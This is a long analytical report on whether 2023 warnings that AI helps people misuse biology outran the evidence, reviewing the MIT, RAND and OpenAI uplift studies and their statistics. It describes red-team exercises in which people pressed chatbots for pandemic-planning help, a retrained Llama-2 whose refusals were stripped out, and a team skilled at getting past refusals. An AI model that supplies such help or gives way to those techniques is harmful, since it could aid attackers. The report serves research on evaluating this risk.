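# Whether biosecurity institutions' warnings about AI outran the evidence that AI helps people misuse biology

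## What is being disputed, and what would settle it?

Biosecurity means preventing the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Since 2023, biosecurity organisations have warned that artificial intelligence could help people make biological weapons. In *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (2023), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, said that AI tools for biology could cause a global catastrophe and called for urgent action. Critics replied that such warnings rested on very little evidence. An anonymous blogger who writes as 1a3orn checked the citations in one policy paper, which argued for a ban on powerful open-source language models, and concluded in *Propaganda or Science* that they gave "an illusion of evidence". Semafor reported in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*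 that AI researchers shared the post on social media. A year later, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the available research in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and judged that current systems posed no immediate risk.

While the dispute continues, governments and companies must decide whether a developer may publish a model's weights (the numerical parameters that let anyone run it on their own machines), what tests a model should pass before release, and where to put money. In 2026 the British government set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funds, and OpenAI and Anthropic committed up to £200 million more, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. If the warnings overstated the danger, some of this effort is misplaced and researchers may lose useful open tools for no benefit, but the harm could be far greater if the critics understated it.

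The organisations that issued warnings have different backgrounds. NTI works on nuclear as well as biological threats. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is a university centre that studies epidemics, and RAND is an American think tank that has long advised the US government. SecureBio, a smaller non-profit, works on pandemic preparedness and writes biology tests for AI models. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) points out that worry about the misuse of biology is older than this software. The new question is whether, and how, AI changes the problem, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made it pressing. President Biden's executive order on AI called for a study of the question in October 2023, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, carried it out. Biosecurity specialists and AI developers were soon working together. Participants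 in NTI's 2023 study included people from RAND, Johns Hopkins, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By September 2026, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) could list twenty organisations that do or fund such work, not counting AI companies. Those companies have also issued warnings, but they sell the product in question and are not biosecurity institutions.

### Three claims

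People on both sides tend to conflate three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that currently available AI models already help attackers in a way that matters, the second is that later models will, and the third is that governments and developers should act now.

To test whether AI already helps people misuse biology, researchers need to compare people who have a current model with similar people who do not, on realistic tasks. A transcript of a chatbot giving a worrying answer is not enough, because the same person might have found the information without the chatbot. Supporting the forecast that future models will help requires a trend in what models can do and a reason to think that the improving abilities are the ones attackers lack. Rising test scores show the trend but do not show that attackers lack those abilities.

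Settling the policy claim requires evidence about the size of the possible harm, the downsides of the measure, and the losses from waiting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Published model weights make the dilemma harder because nobody can recall them. The answer can also differ by measure. David Manheim, who runs a research group on long-term risks, told the AI publication Transformer, in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that most of what should be done to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. A government could take those steps whatever it believed about chatbots, but the case for banning open models depends heavily on the forecast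 of how much AI will help people misuse biology.

Evidence against the present claim therefore does not refute the forecast or the policy claim. Peppin and colleagues found no immediate risk but still asked for more rigorous study of future models. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) warned of risks that he called "still largely speculative", yet he thought it prudent to prepare for them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

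Still, a disappointing test of today's models can bear on the forecast, and how much depends on why people failed. If they failed because the chatbot gave them wrong answers, a better model would give better ones, and the forecast stands. If the answers were good but people could not do the hands-on work, a model with still better answers may not help them much either. Much of the later dispute is about which explanation is correct.

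### Uplift

Most studies try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it, all else being equal. Much of what a chatbot can explain is already on the web, so a fair test lets the comparison group, which researchers call an internet-only control, search the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as performance beyond what people manage with internet resources alone.

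In an invented example, a researcher gives 200 volunteers a hard written task. One hundred may search the web, and 10 of them succeed. The other hundred may search the web and use an AI model, and 15 succeed. The difference in success rates is 5 percentage points, and the ratio is 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5. Both figures are correct, but they leave different impressions, so a reader needs both. A rise from 0.1% to 0.15% also has a ratio of 1.5, but it means one extra success per 2,000 people. A rise from 80% to 85% is also 5 points, but its ratio is only 1.06.

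Two hundred volunteers would not be enough to establish either number. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, more than a quarter of the time. The researcher would have to report a null result, meaning that the study found no statistically significant difference, which doesn't prove that there is none. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For a true rise from 10% to 15%, a study with 100 people in each group has a power of about one in five. Reaching the customary four in five would take nearly 700 people in each group.

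Even a perfect measurement of uplift on a written task would not measure the risk of an attack. The volunteers were given their task, but an attacker has to want to do harm, get hold of materials, have the laboratory skill, and deliver the weapon to its victims. Part of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Suppose 1,000 people have the intent, 10% of them can solve the written task without the model and 15% can with it, and one in a hundred of those who solve it could manage everything that comes after. Then 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 1 person succeeds without the model, and 1,000 × 0.15 × 0.01 = 1.5 succeed with it. The ratio is the same as on the written task only because the example assumes the model doesn't affect the later stages. If none of the 1,000 has the laboratory skill, nobody succeeds with or without the model. If the model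 also coaches people in the laboratory and doubles their odds there, 1.5 becomes 3. All these figures scale with the number of people who have the intent, which no uplift study measures.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made a fuller calculation of the same kind for attackers who act alone. He multiplied the number of people with a given training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would not be stopped, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic; a final term estimates the deaths. He then assumed that AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a complex virus by 10 percentage points and also helped them plan. He estimated that the yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which is less than one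 percentage point but a nearly sevenfold increase. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and reached similar middle estimates, all with wide uncertainty. Righetti acknowledges that most of the inputs are judgements.

### Which tools, and in whose hands

In these warnings, "AI" refers to two kinds of software. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, learns mainly from text and answers questions in ordinary language. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and is used mostly by specialists to design molecules. Sandbrink argued that LLMs may let more people do what experts already can, while design tools may increase the maximum harm that a skilled group could cause.

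A study in which beginners do no better with a chatbot is therefore evidence about access, not about the ceiling. The National Academies' study is evidence about the ceiling, but it excluded general-purpose chatbots, so its findings about design tools cannot show whether ChatGPT helps a novice. The separation between chatbots and design tools may not last. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects people to put their biology questions to AI agents, which will run the specialist tools and explain the results.

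How much AI helps depends as much on the user as on the model. A model might greatly improve a novice's written answers without making that person any more capable in a laboratory. The same model might add little to a virologist's test score yet get the virologist past the one obstacle holding up the work. Lalitha Sundaram, who studies biological risk at Cambridge, says AI's usefulness depends on the stage of the work and on what the people involved can already do and absorb. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices, although headlines usually feature novices with chatbots.

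### The ladder of evidence

Evidence about uplift ranges from easy to gather to nearly unobtainable, and anecdotes are the easiest to gather. Sandbrink describes a one-hour exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots to collect information relevant to causing a pandemic. As he notes, no second group tried the same task with a search engine, so nobody could tell what the chatbots had added.

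The next kind of evidence is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are cheap to run, repeatable, and can compare models from one year to the next, so they are the main evidence for a trend. But they test the model without a human user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release often seems to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

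In a written-plan study, participants with and without a model draft a plan or answer technical questions, and the researchers compare the results. RAND and OpenAI ran studies of this type in 2024 and found that the models gave little or no measurable help. Zhang and colleagues used later models and gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks, all done on a screen. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

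In a laboratory trial, people do the physical work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot that compared ChatGPT o1 plus the internet with the internet alone, calls what such trials look for "real uplift risk", because describing a biological threat is so different from making one, especially for people without expertise. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices and found that LLMs did not substantially increase the completion of complex procedures, though they were associated with a modest benefit, a result far from 4.16. This contrast calls for caution because most participants in both groups failed to finish the whole workflow, which reduced the trial's statistical power, according to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models respond to dangerous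 biological requests. Also, novices are not the people most of Transformer's interviewees feared.

The strongest evidence would be a real incident in which investigators could establish what the AI had contributed. Transformer's overview, from early 2026, found no AI-enabled biological attack to examine. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed attempts to use its model Claude in ways that might further the development of biological weapons, as the Argentine outlet El Destape reported in *¿La IA puede crear armas biológicas?*. The attempts are evidence that some users seek such help, but they cannot alone settle whether Claude's answers would have helped them more than a search engine.

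Stronger evidence also takes longer to produce. Hong and colleagues ran their trial between June and August 2025 and published in February 2026, when developers already had stronger models on sale. The best evidence on whether AI helps people now is therefore always a little out of date, while the forecast has to rely on benchmarks, which are current but far removed from laboratory work. A series of laboratory trials, each with an internet-only control and enough participants, repeated as models improve, would come closest to settling the dispute. If success in the laboratory rose along with benchmark scores, the forecasters would be right to treat the scores as a warning. If it stayed flat through several generations of models, the critics would have the stronger case. Neither result would show what would be lost if a government banned open models.

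### What it means to outrun the evidence

A warning outran the evidence if it was stronger than the evidence available at the time justified, whatever happened later. Anyone who announced in 2023, based on an uncontrolled exercise, that chatbots were already giving terrorists decisive help was overclaiming, and models' high scores in 2025 don't change that. But it was not overclaiming to write in 2023 that later models might give such help, if the writer offered reasons, even if a trial in 2025 found little benefit.

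The exact wording therefore matters, and it was often careful. In the document that called for urgent action, NTI also wrote of "tremendous uncertainty" about future capabilities and said that "significant barriers would remain" for a malicious novice with a chatbot. A claim that something "could" happen needs little support, so every sentence in a hedged warning can be supported while readers come away believing something much stronger. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted headlines that gave the impression that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within reach of any malicious actor. Where the public version of a warning went beyond its support, the fault may lie with the institution, with a policy writer who cited it for more than it contained, or with an editor who exaggerated it in a headline.

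## What did the biosecurity institutions say, and on what evidence?

The main warnings came out between June and November 2023. By then, NTI, RAND and the MIT researchers whose exercises were cited most often had not published any study comparing people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet. They relied on expert opinion, the history of failed weapons programmes, and exercises in which volunteers or specialists questioned chatbots. Some of this evidence supports a warning, though usually a weaker one than the most widely quoted sentences gave.

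### Expert opinion

The fullest of these documents is NTI's October 2023 report. Its five authors interviewed more than 30 specialists in AI, biosecurity, biological research and technology governance, and in August 2023 they discussed their preliminary findings with interviewees and other experts at an online workshop. They ran no experiment and did not try to bring the specialists to a consensus. They wrote the recommendations themselves, including the call for urgent action, and noted that the specialists did not necessarily share them.

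The interviewees agreed on less than the call might suggest. Nearly all of them thought that a malicious person could use an LLM to learn how to cause harm with a pathogen or toxin, but they disagreed about how much that mattered. Some told NTI that chatbots gather information faster but add very little to what internet searches already provide. NTI also recorded a belief that LLMs would help people with some training move into neighbouring fields. A molecular biologist might use a chatbot to learn virology, for example, and would be better able than a beginner to spot its mistakes. The experts also disagreed about how much tacit knowledge a chatbot could supply and how much an attacker would need. NTI acknowledged that its interviewees were already divided on the question that uplift studies try to answer. However, it attributed opinions to "some", "many" or "a few" experts without giving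 numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether "some" means three people or fifteen.

NTI attached substantial caveats to its concerns about chatbots. LLMs draw on public information, so they are likely to help most with methods that are already well described. They can state falsehoods convincingly, and a novice may not notice. A malicious beginner would still need money, infrastructure, materials and tacit knowledge. Some interviewees worried more about biological design tools, which might one day produce agents more harmful than those found in nature, but NTI listed obstacles there too. Experts who work with protein design tools, the most mature kind, reported that 20 to 50% of designs succeed in the tasks where the tools do best, and users must test the designs in a laboratory to find out which ones work. NTI was uncertain whether or when such tools could reliably design anything as complex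 as a pathogen.

The phrase "global biological catastrophe" refers to "AI-bio capabilities", NTI's umbrella term for chatbots, design tools and laboratory automation, whereas the caveats concern each tool separately. A reader who sees the phrase on the first page of the summary could easily think it is about ChatGPT. NTI had a reason to group the tools, since some interviewees expected that chatbots would eventually make design tools simple to operate, which would give less expert people the more dangerous capability. Interviews can support the claim that a catastrophe is possible, because specialists can describe how it might happen and where that account breaks down. Interviews give little idea of how likely it is, and NTI offered no estimate.

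NTI based its case for urgency on the speed of the technology, since it had no observed harm to cite. It acknowledged "significant uncertainty" about AI and biology, then wrote that "it is clear that addressing these risks requires urgent action". Both statements can hold if AI developers move faster than governments, because work on a safeguard that takes years to agree has to start before anyone knows whether it is necessary. NTI's six recommendations depend on that reasoning to different degrees. Better pandemic preparedness and stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA would be worth having even if chatbots turned out to be useless to attackers, but an international forum to develop safeguards for AI models would then be much harder to justify.

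Sandbrink was a doctoral researcher at Oxford, and NTI adapted his diagram of the two kinds of tool for its own report. He based his argument on past attempts to make biological weapons, considering why they may have failed and whether a chatbot would have removed the obstacle. One of his cases is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to make such weapons. According to one hypothesis, the cult's lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, misunderstood a basic fact about the agent he was working on. When Sandbrink tested ChatGPT in June 2023, it readily explained that fact.

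A textbook might also have corrected the scientist, and he would have had to know there was something to ask. Sandbrink answers that a chatbot, unlike a search engine, can point out things a user did not know to ask about. Uplift could plausibly arise this way, but one retrospective example cannot show that it does, and Sandbrink notes that the cult also failed for other reasons.

He was more specific than NTI about tacit knowledge. He expected AI assistants to help little with muscle memory, such as handling a pipette. He thought they might supply the small, unwritten adjustments to a procedure, if somebody could put them into words, and the understanding that usually comes only from people in several disciplines working together. If he is right, a good chatbot should help beginners more with laboratory tasks that depend on troubleshooting than with those that depend on manual skill, which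 a trial could check. He also warned that even a poor chatbot might make laboratory work look achievable, in which case more people may try it and one of them may succeed.

### What people got out of chatbots

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the one-hour exercise that Sandbrink faulted for having no comparison group. In an MIT course, students without a scientific background, together with instructors, formed three groups of three or four. Each group shared one computer for using GPT-4 and other chatbots, and members could also use search engines on their own devices. The groups' task was to get the chatbots to guide them through planning a pandemic. Each group then reported what it had found, and the researchers based the paper on those reports. They described it as "a qualitative classroom exercise,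 not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments".

The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and explained how people obtain and work with such viruses. There were only three groups and no internet-only control, but even a control of the same size would have shown little about whether the chatbots helped. Suppose three more groups had used only the web and all failed, while all three chatbot groups succeeded. If chatbots made no difference and three of the six groups were going to succeed anyway, chance would still produce a split that clean, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. The students were also not typical novices, since they had already heard experts discuss biological risk.

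The students also had no time to have a chatbot talk them through a laboratory protocol, let alone to carry one out. Soice and colleagues accepted that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics", and they judged none of the four suggested viruses especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic. They attributed this more to the limits of publicly available knowledge about dangerous viruses than to any weakness of the chatbots. That may be correct, but they brought that opinion to the exercise, and three groups asking questions for an hour could not have tested it.

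On 16 October 2023, RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023), which presented preliminary results from a red-team study, an exercise in which people play attackers so that researchers can assess a risk. The teams questioned LLMs within fictional attack scenarios. The models produced some worrying text, but the abstract described whether that text would help anyone carry out an attack as "a subject for future research". RAND's web summary, partly copied in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, opened less guardedly, suggesting that attacks that once failed for lack of information might succeed if AI supplied it. This assumes that missing information was what stopped earlier attackers, which the interim findings did not test. The same three researchers returned to the operational question in *The operational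 risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks* (2024) and found no measurable help from LLMs.

The second MIT study, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), examined what happens when a developer publishes a model's weights and other people remove its safeguards. The researchers recruited 17 people through professional networks around Boston, from complete non-experts to graduate students of synthetic biology, but no virologists. Each participant posed as an openly malicious user and spent one to three hours trying to find out how to obtain the virus behind a historic pandemic. The researchers chose that virus because immunity to its descendants makes it unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today. Participants could search the web. They also questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, then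 the largest model with published weights: the ordinary chat version, which refuses dangerous requests, and a version that others had retrained to answer anything.

Gopal and colleagues then compared the chat logs with a private checklist of the information a person would need. The ordinary version almost always refused, while the retrained one nearly always tried to answer, and all but one participant found it much more helpful. No participant assembled enough information to obtain the virus, though one came very close. Part of the difficulty was that the model invented references and facts, which wasted participants' time. When a participant had missed an item, the researchers asked the retrained model about it themselves and found that it could answer if asked in the right way. But they already knew the answers and could disregard the wrong ones, so this test showed what information the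 model contained but little about what a novice could extract.

The comparison between the two versions is a reasonable test of safeguards, although only 11 of the 17 participants closely followed the instruction to ask only openly malicious questions. It shows that publishing weights lets other people undo a developer's refusals. It does not measure uplift, because every participant had both versions and the web, and no one had the web alone. The missing web-only group matters more because the researchers drew up the checklist knowing that online resources and scientific papers already contained enough to map out several routes. A group with only a search engine could in principle have scored just as well.

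They anticipated this objection and replied that "our claim is not that LLMs provide information that is otherwise unattainable". They argued that chatbots make such information quicker to find and easier to understand, and that people attempt more when a thing looks easy. This is a sensible position, and many users of chatbots would recognise the experience. It is also a claim about uplift, because it implies that chatbots are quicker and easier to use than a search engine. Testing it would require an internet-only control.

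The two MIT studies are not independent. Kevin Esvelt, of MIT's Media Laboratory and SecureBio, conceived the class exercise and was one of four people who conceived the later study. Emily Soice, the first author of the earlier paper, led the participants' sessions in the later study. Gopal and colleagues also wrote that their results echoed what other groups had found about planning attacks with chatbots, and cited RAND's interim report, in which Mouton and colleagues had left the practical effect open. By the end of October 2023, a reader could find several documents that raised similar concerns, but none that had measured how much a chatbot adds.

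### Current help, future help and calls to act

Some institutions issued warnings without claiming to have new evidence. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave written testimony titled *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* to a US Senate subcommittee on 8 November 2023. He warned about the return of viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, and about the creation of entirely new agents that could start a pandemic. AI models, he wrote, "could now or in the foreseeable future be misused to purposefully create such threats". Claims about present and future misuse need different evidence. His sentence would be true even if such misuse were possible only in the future, but a senator could reasonably conclude that it was already possible. The same sentence also grouped LLMs with design tools, though the two raise different worries about different people.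 Inglesby asked for work on safeguards to start "today".

His centre had taken a milder position that summer. In *Center for Health Security applauds the introduction of 2 critical bills* (2023), it welcomed a bill on the security of gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, and the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act. People can support assessing a risk without believing it is large, so this call for action on AI needed very little evidence.

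The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was unusual in warning that the threat could be exaggerated. In *Report launch*, which introduced the centre's study of AI and biological weapons, Nelson and Rose wrote that without "a calibrated understanding" people might overstate the threats or fail to recognise them. They described the threat as a potential for new capabilities that may lower barriers to misuse. Smith, Rose and colleagues wrote a separate policy paper for the government about software trained on biological data, *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk from AI-enabled biological tools*. They argued that such tools could help at several steps of developing a weapon. Both documents are about what AI could do, and neither introduction includes a claim that chatbots were already helping attackers.

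Sorted by the three claims, the documents with a fuller argument compare as follows.

| Document | Basis | AI already helps attackers | Later AI will help them | Act now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, June 2023 | One-hour class exercise, three groups, no control | Yes for finding information, not yet for causing a pandemic | Yes, stated flatly | Outside tests before release, removal of dangerous papers from training data, checks on DNA orders |
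| Sandbrink, 2023 | Historical cases and reasoning | Open question | Likely for some barriers, but "largely speculative" | Tests before release, mandatory checks on DNA orders |
| Mouton and colleagues, October 2023 | Red teams questioning LLMs, preliminary results | Open question | Possible | Warning of a gap in regulation |
| NTI, October 2023 | More than 30 interviews and a workshop | Experts disagree | Possible, up to a global catastrophe | Yes, urgently, with six recommendations |
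| Gopal and colleagues, October 2023 | 17 participants, two versions of one model, no internet-only control | Not enough to make open release a net harm, "arguably" | Yes, stated flatly | Liability and insurance for developers who release weights |
| Inglesby, November 2023 | Expert testimony | "Now or in the foreseeable future" | Same phrase | Yes, "today" |

The warnings depend mostly on a forecast about future models. Only the two MIT papers state it without a hedge, and their statements are not equally strong. Gopal and colleagues concluded that "sufficiently capable" future models will help people cause pandemics unless somebody safeguards them properly. That is close to true by definition, because a model that did not help would not count as sufficiently capable. The useful questions are how capable a model has to be and when one will get there, and an experiment on one 2023 model could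 not answer either. Elsewhere the researchers dropped the qualifier, writing that the models of the time had arguably not crossed the point at which open release does more harm than good, but adding, "Future models will."

The 2023 documents based their forecast on general progress in AI. Gopal and colleagues cited past improvement and expected models to invent fewer facts. NTI noted that in 2017 AI experts had expected language models to match human proficiency by 2050, while more recent estimates put the date as early as 2024. These were good grounds for expecting chatbots to become more fluent and accurate, which would remove the obstacle that had slowed Gopal's participants so much. That progress gave much less reason to expect AI to overcome a lack of materials, money or laboratory skill, which NTI had itself listed as remaining obstacles.

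The policy proposals varied. Soice and colleagues wanted developers to leave the most dangerous papers out of training data, and estimated that these made up less than 1% of the publications in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. They acknowledged that this would hinder research in the affected fields, but thought the harm distant compared with the benefit. Gopal and colleagues proposed that a developer who releases a model's weights should be liable for damage above a catastrophic threshold, whoever causes it, and should have to insure against it, much as the owners of nuclear power plants do. They did not ask for a ban on open models. One attraction of the scheme is that insurers, rather than legislators, would have to judge how dangerous a model is, and would charge little for one that testers had found harmless. But insurers would face the same shortage of evidence, and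 if they priced the risk on the researchers' forecast, the premium might stop a release that a controlled study would have shown to be safe.

### Where the caveats went missing

NTI's press release left out major caveats that appear in its report. *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*, the release NTI issued on the same day as President Biden's executive order, keeps the possible global catastrophe, the 30 interviews and the promised benefits of AI for medicine. It turns the six recommendations into "six urgent steps" and omits the disagreement among the experts, the false statements that can mislead a novice, and the list of barriers that would remain. In the release, Nicole Wheeler, who co-wrote the report, says that information about manipulating biological systems "is now easily accessible to a wide population via large language models". Taken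 literally, that sentence is supported by the report, but the report also includes some interviewees' reply that the same information was already accessible through a search engine. The release omits that reply.

RAND handled this better in its newsletter that week. It repeated the dramatic opening about attacks that might now succeed, and said that LLMs could produce text that might assist in planning one. But it also told subscribers that "it remains to be seen" whether existing models posed a new level of threat beyond the harmful information already online. This is the question of uplift, and RAND raised it in an email for general readers, so a short format does not force an institution to leave it out.

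The abstract of the MIT paper omitted the exercise's caveats before any press officer or journalist was involved. Only in the methods section, at the end of the paper, did Soice and colleagues acknowledge that it was not a rigorous experiment. In the abstract, they wrote that once scientists had credibly identified viruses able to cause a pandemic, LLMs would make them "widely accessible", even to people who had hardly worked in a laboratory, although no one in the exercise had gained access to a virus. Gopal and colleagues made a similar but smaller omission. They wrote in their abstract that the retrained model gave some participants "nearly all key information needed to obtain the virus", but reported only in the body of the paper that no participant had obtained enough information.

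Headline writers therefore had strong material. Lentzos and colleagues list three headlines, the most alarming of which is Vox's "ChatGPT could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy". Nothing in NTI's or RAND's findings supports "horrifyingly easy". The phrase is closer to the MIT abstract, in which Soice and colleagues wrote that LLMs "may also confer easy access" to technologies capable of great harm. Foreign Policy's headline was a question, "Can chatbots help you build a bioweapon?", which fairly reflected what was known at the time.

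*Science* had published a news story on the MIT exercise, and more reports followed. Critics were not always careful with the details either. Lentzos and colleagues, who wrote their article to correct the hype, called the exercise a "thought experiment" with undergraduates. Soice and colleagues describe real students questioning real chatbots for an hour and do not say that the students were undergraduates.

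## What did the RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024 show?

In January 2024 RAND and OpenAI each published a study comparing people who had a chatbot and the internet with people who had only the internet, a comparison the warnings of 2023 had lacked. Neither team found a statistically significant benefit from the chatbot. At RAND, groups with a chatbot wrote slightly worse plans than groups without one, although the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. At OpenAI, people with GPT-4 scored higher, especially biologists, while the statistical significance of their improvement depends on how one corrects for running many tests at once.

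### RAND's fifteen teams

Mouton and colleagues divided 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, into teams of three. Twelve teams made up the main experiment. Each played a hostile group in one of four fictional scenarios (a doomsday cult in one, a private military company in another) and had to write a plan for a biological attack that suited the group's aims and resources. In every scenario, one team could use only the internet, another could also use a chatbot labelled LLM A, and a third could use the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B. Mouton and colleagues assigned the tools at random. They did not name the two models, which dated from the summer of 2023, because they did not want readers to draw conclusions about particular products.

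Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. The researchers suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew LLMs. The participants were therefore not novices, though some knew little about how past biological attacks had been planned or why they had failed.

Eight experts scored the plans on a scale from 1, for a wholly unworkable plan, to 9, for a flawless one. Four judged whether the biology was feasible, and four judged operations, meaning whether the attackers could carry out the rest of the plan with the resources they had. The experts first scored the plans separately, then met for two days, heard the reasons behind the lowest and highest scores for each plan, and scored again. Mouton and colleagues defined a plan's viability as the square root of the product of its biological and operational scores.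 One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability was √(4.50 × 1.25) = 2.37, below the ordinary average of 2.88. Lopsided plans score lower under this formula than under an average because an attack needs both halves to work.

The main teams received these viability scores.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
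| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with an LLM averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the internet-only teams (p = 0.64). If the LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in 64% of such experiments. Teams using LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams using LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25).

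None of the plans reached 7, the lowest "satisfactory" score, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that none was detailed and accurate enough for an effective attack. The best of the twelve scored 5.11, however, and the scale defines a 5 as a plan with several modest flaws that require some attention. The experts judged only the written plans, and the researchers expected laboratory work to be harder than planning.

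The chat logs and the teams' comments suggest why the models added so little. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of its users went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more readily, but it gave useful material in small pieces, and its users had to check its answers. The team using LLM B in the first scenario was pleased with it and reported getting the information it needed, but the team's plan scored 1.98, the lowest of the twelve. People can therefore find a chatbot helpful and still do poor work with it, which is a reason for caution about the 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues, in which nearly every participant found a retrained model much more helpful than the ordinary one.

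Mouton and colleagues also found what they called "unfortunate outputs", in which a model discussed harmful subjects it arguably should have avoided. They compared these outputs with public sources and judged that they generally mirrored information already online. They found no answer that gave a team a decisive piece of information.

### The three extra teams

The researchers added three teams to the third scenario, all with an LLM, and kept them out of the main comparison. Two of these teams had relevant operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all fifteen teams. The popular fear is that a chatbot will turn people like these into competent attackers, and in this exercise it clearly did not. But no similar team worked with the internet alone, so it is unknown whether the chatbots helped them at all.

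The last team did far better, with a plan that scored 5.24, the highest of the fifteen. Its members knew a great deal about LLMs, including how to get past refusals, but had no background in biology or operations. Mouton and colleagues brought them in after seeing the main teams struggle to get useful answers. On its face, this fits the warnings, since people without training in biology used a chatbot skilfully and outperformed teams that had a biologist.

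After reading the logs and talking to the members, Mouton and colleagues attributed the biological part of the plan to diligent reading of published scientific papers, not to the AI. They also found that the team had not relied on the chatbot for its central tactics. The plan was scored more leniently than the others. Because the team started and finished later, only four experts assessed its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. That difference cannot explain the whole result, because taking half a point off leaves 4.74, which would still be second of fifteen.

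Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on logs and recollections. To test it, they would have needed a similar team of quick learners without a chatbot. The result does support their broader observation that a team's members mattered more than whether it had an LLM. But large differences between teams also make it hard for the study to detect a small effect from the LLM.

### How much help could RAND have missed?

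Reviewers have described the size of the RAND study in different ways. Peppin and colleagues listed 45 participants and noted that OpenAI had more than twice as many. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives the sample as 15 teams next to the p-value of 0.64, although that p-value comes from the 12 main teams. The sample size for the statistical comparison is 12, because each team produced one plan and one viability score, and the comparison is between four of those scores and the other eight.

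In this report's calculation from the scores in the table, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts, the difference has a standard error of about 0.46 points and a 95% confidence interval from −1.25 to +0.80. That interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, so RAND's results are consistent with these chatbots making plans anywhere from 1.25 points worse to 0.8 points better.

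A gain of 0.8 would lift the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, which is still poor. The same gain would raise the best of the main teams to 5.9, and a 6 on the scale means a plan with only minor flaws. Nobody has established how points on the scale relate to real-world success, so it is unknown whether an improvement of that size would make an attack more likely. Comparing LLM A's four teams with the four internet-only teams gives a still wider interval, roughly −1.8 to +2.0 (own calculation), so the study provides very little evidence about whether that chatbot alone helped.

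Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. The first figure is somewhat generous, because a gap of one point is about the smallest that would have counted as significant. If the true benefit had been exactly one point, the study would have detected it only about half the time (own calculation), compared with the customary standard of four times in five. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, researchers should make clear what an uplift study does and does not have the power to detect. RAND's researchers had done so a year and a half earlier.

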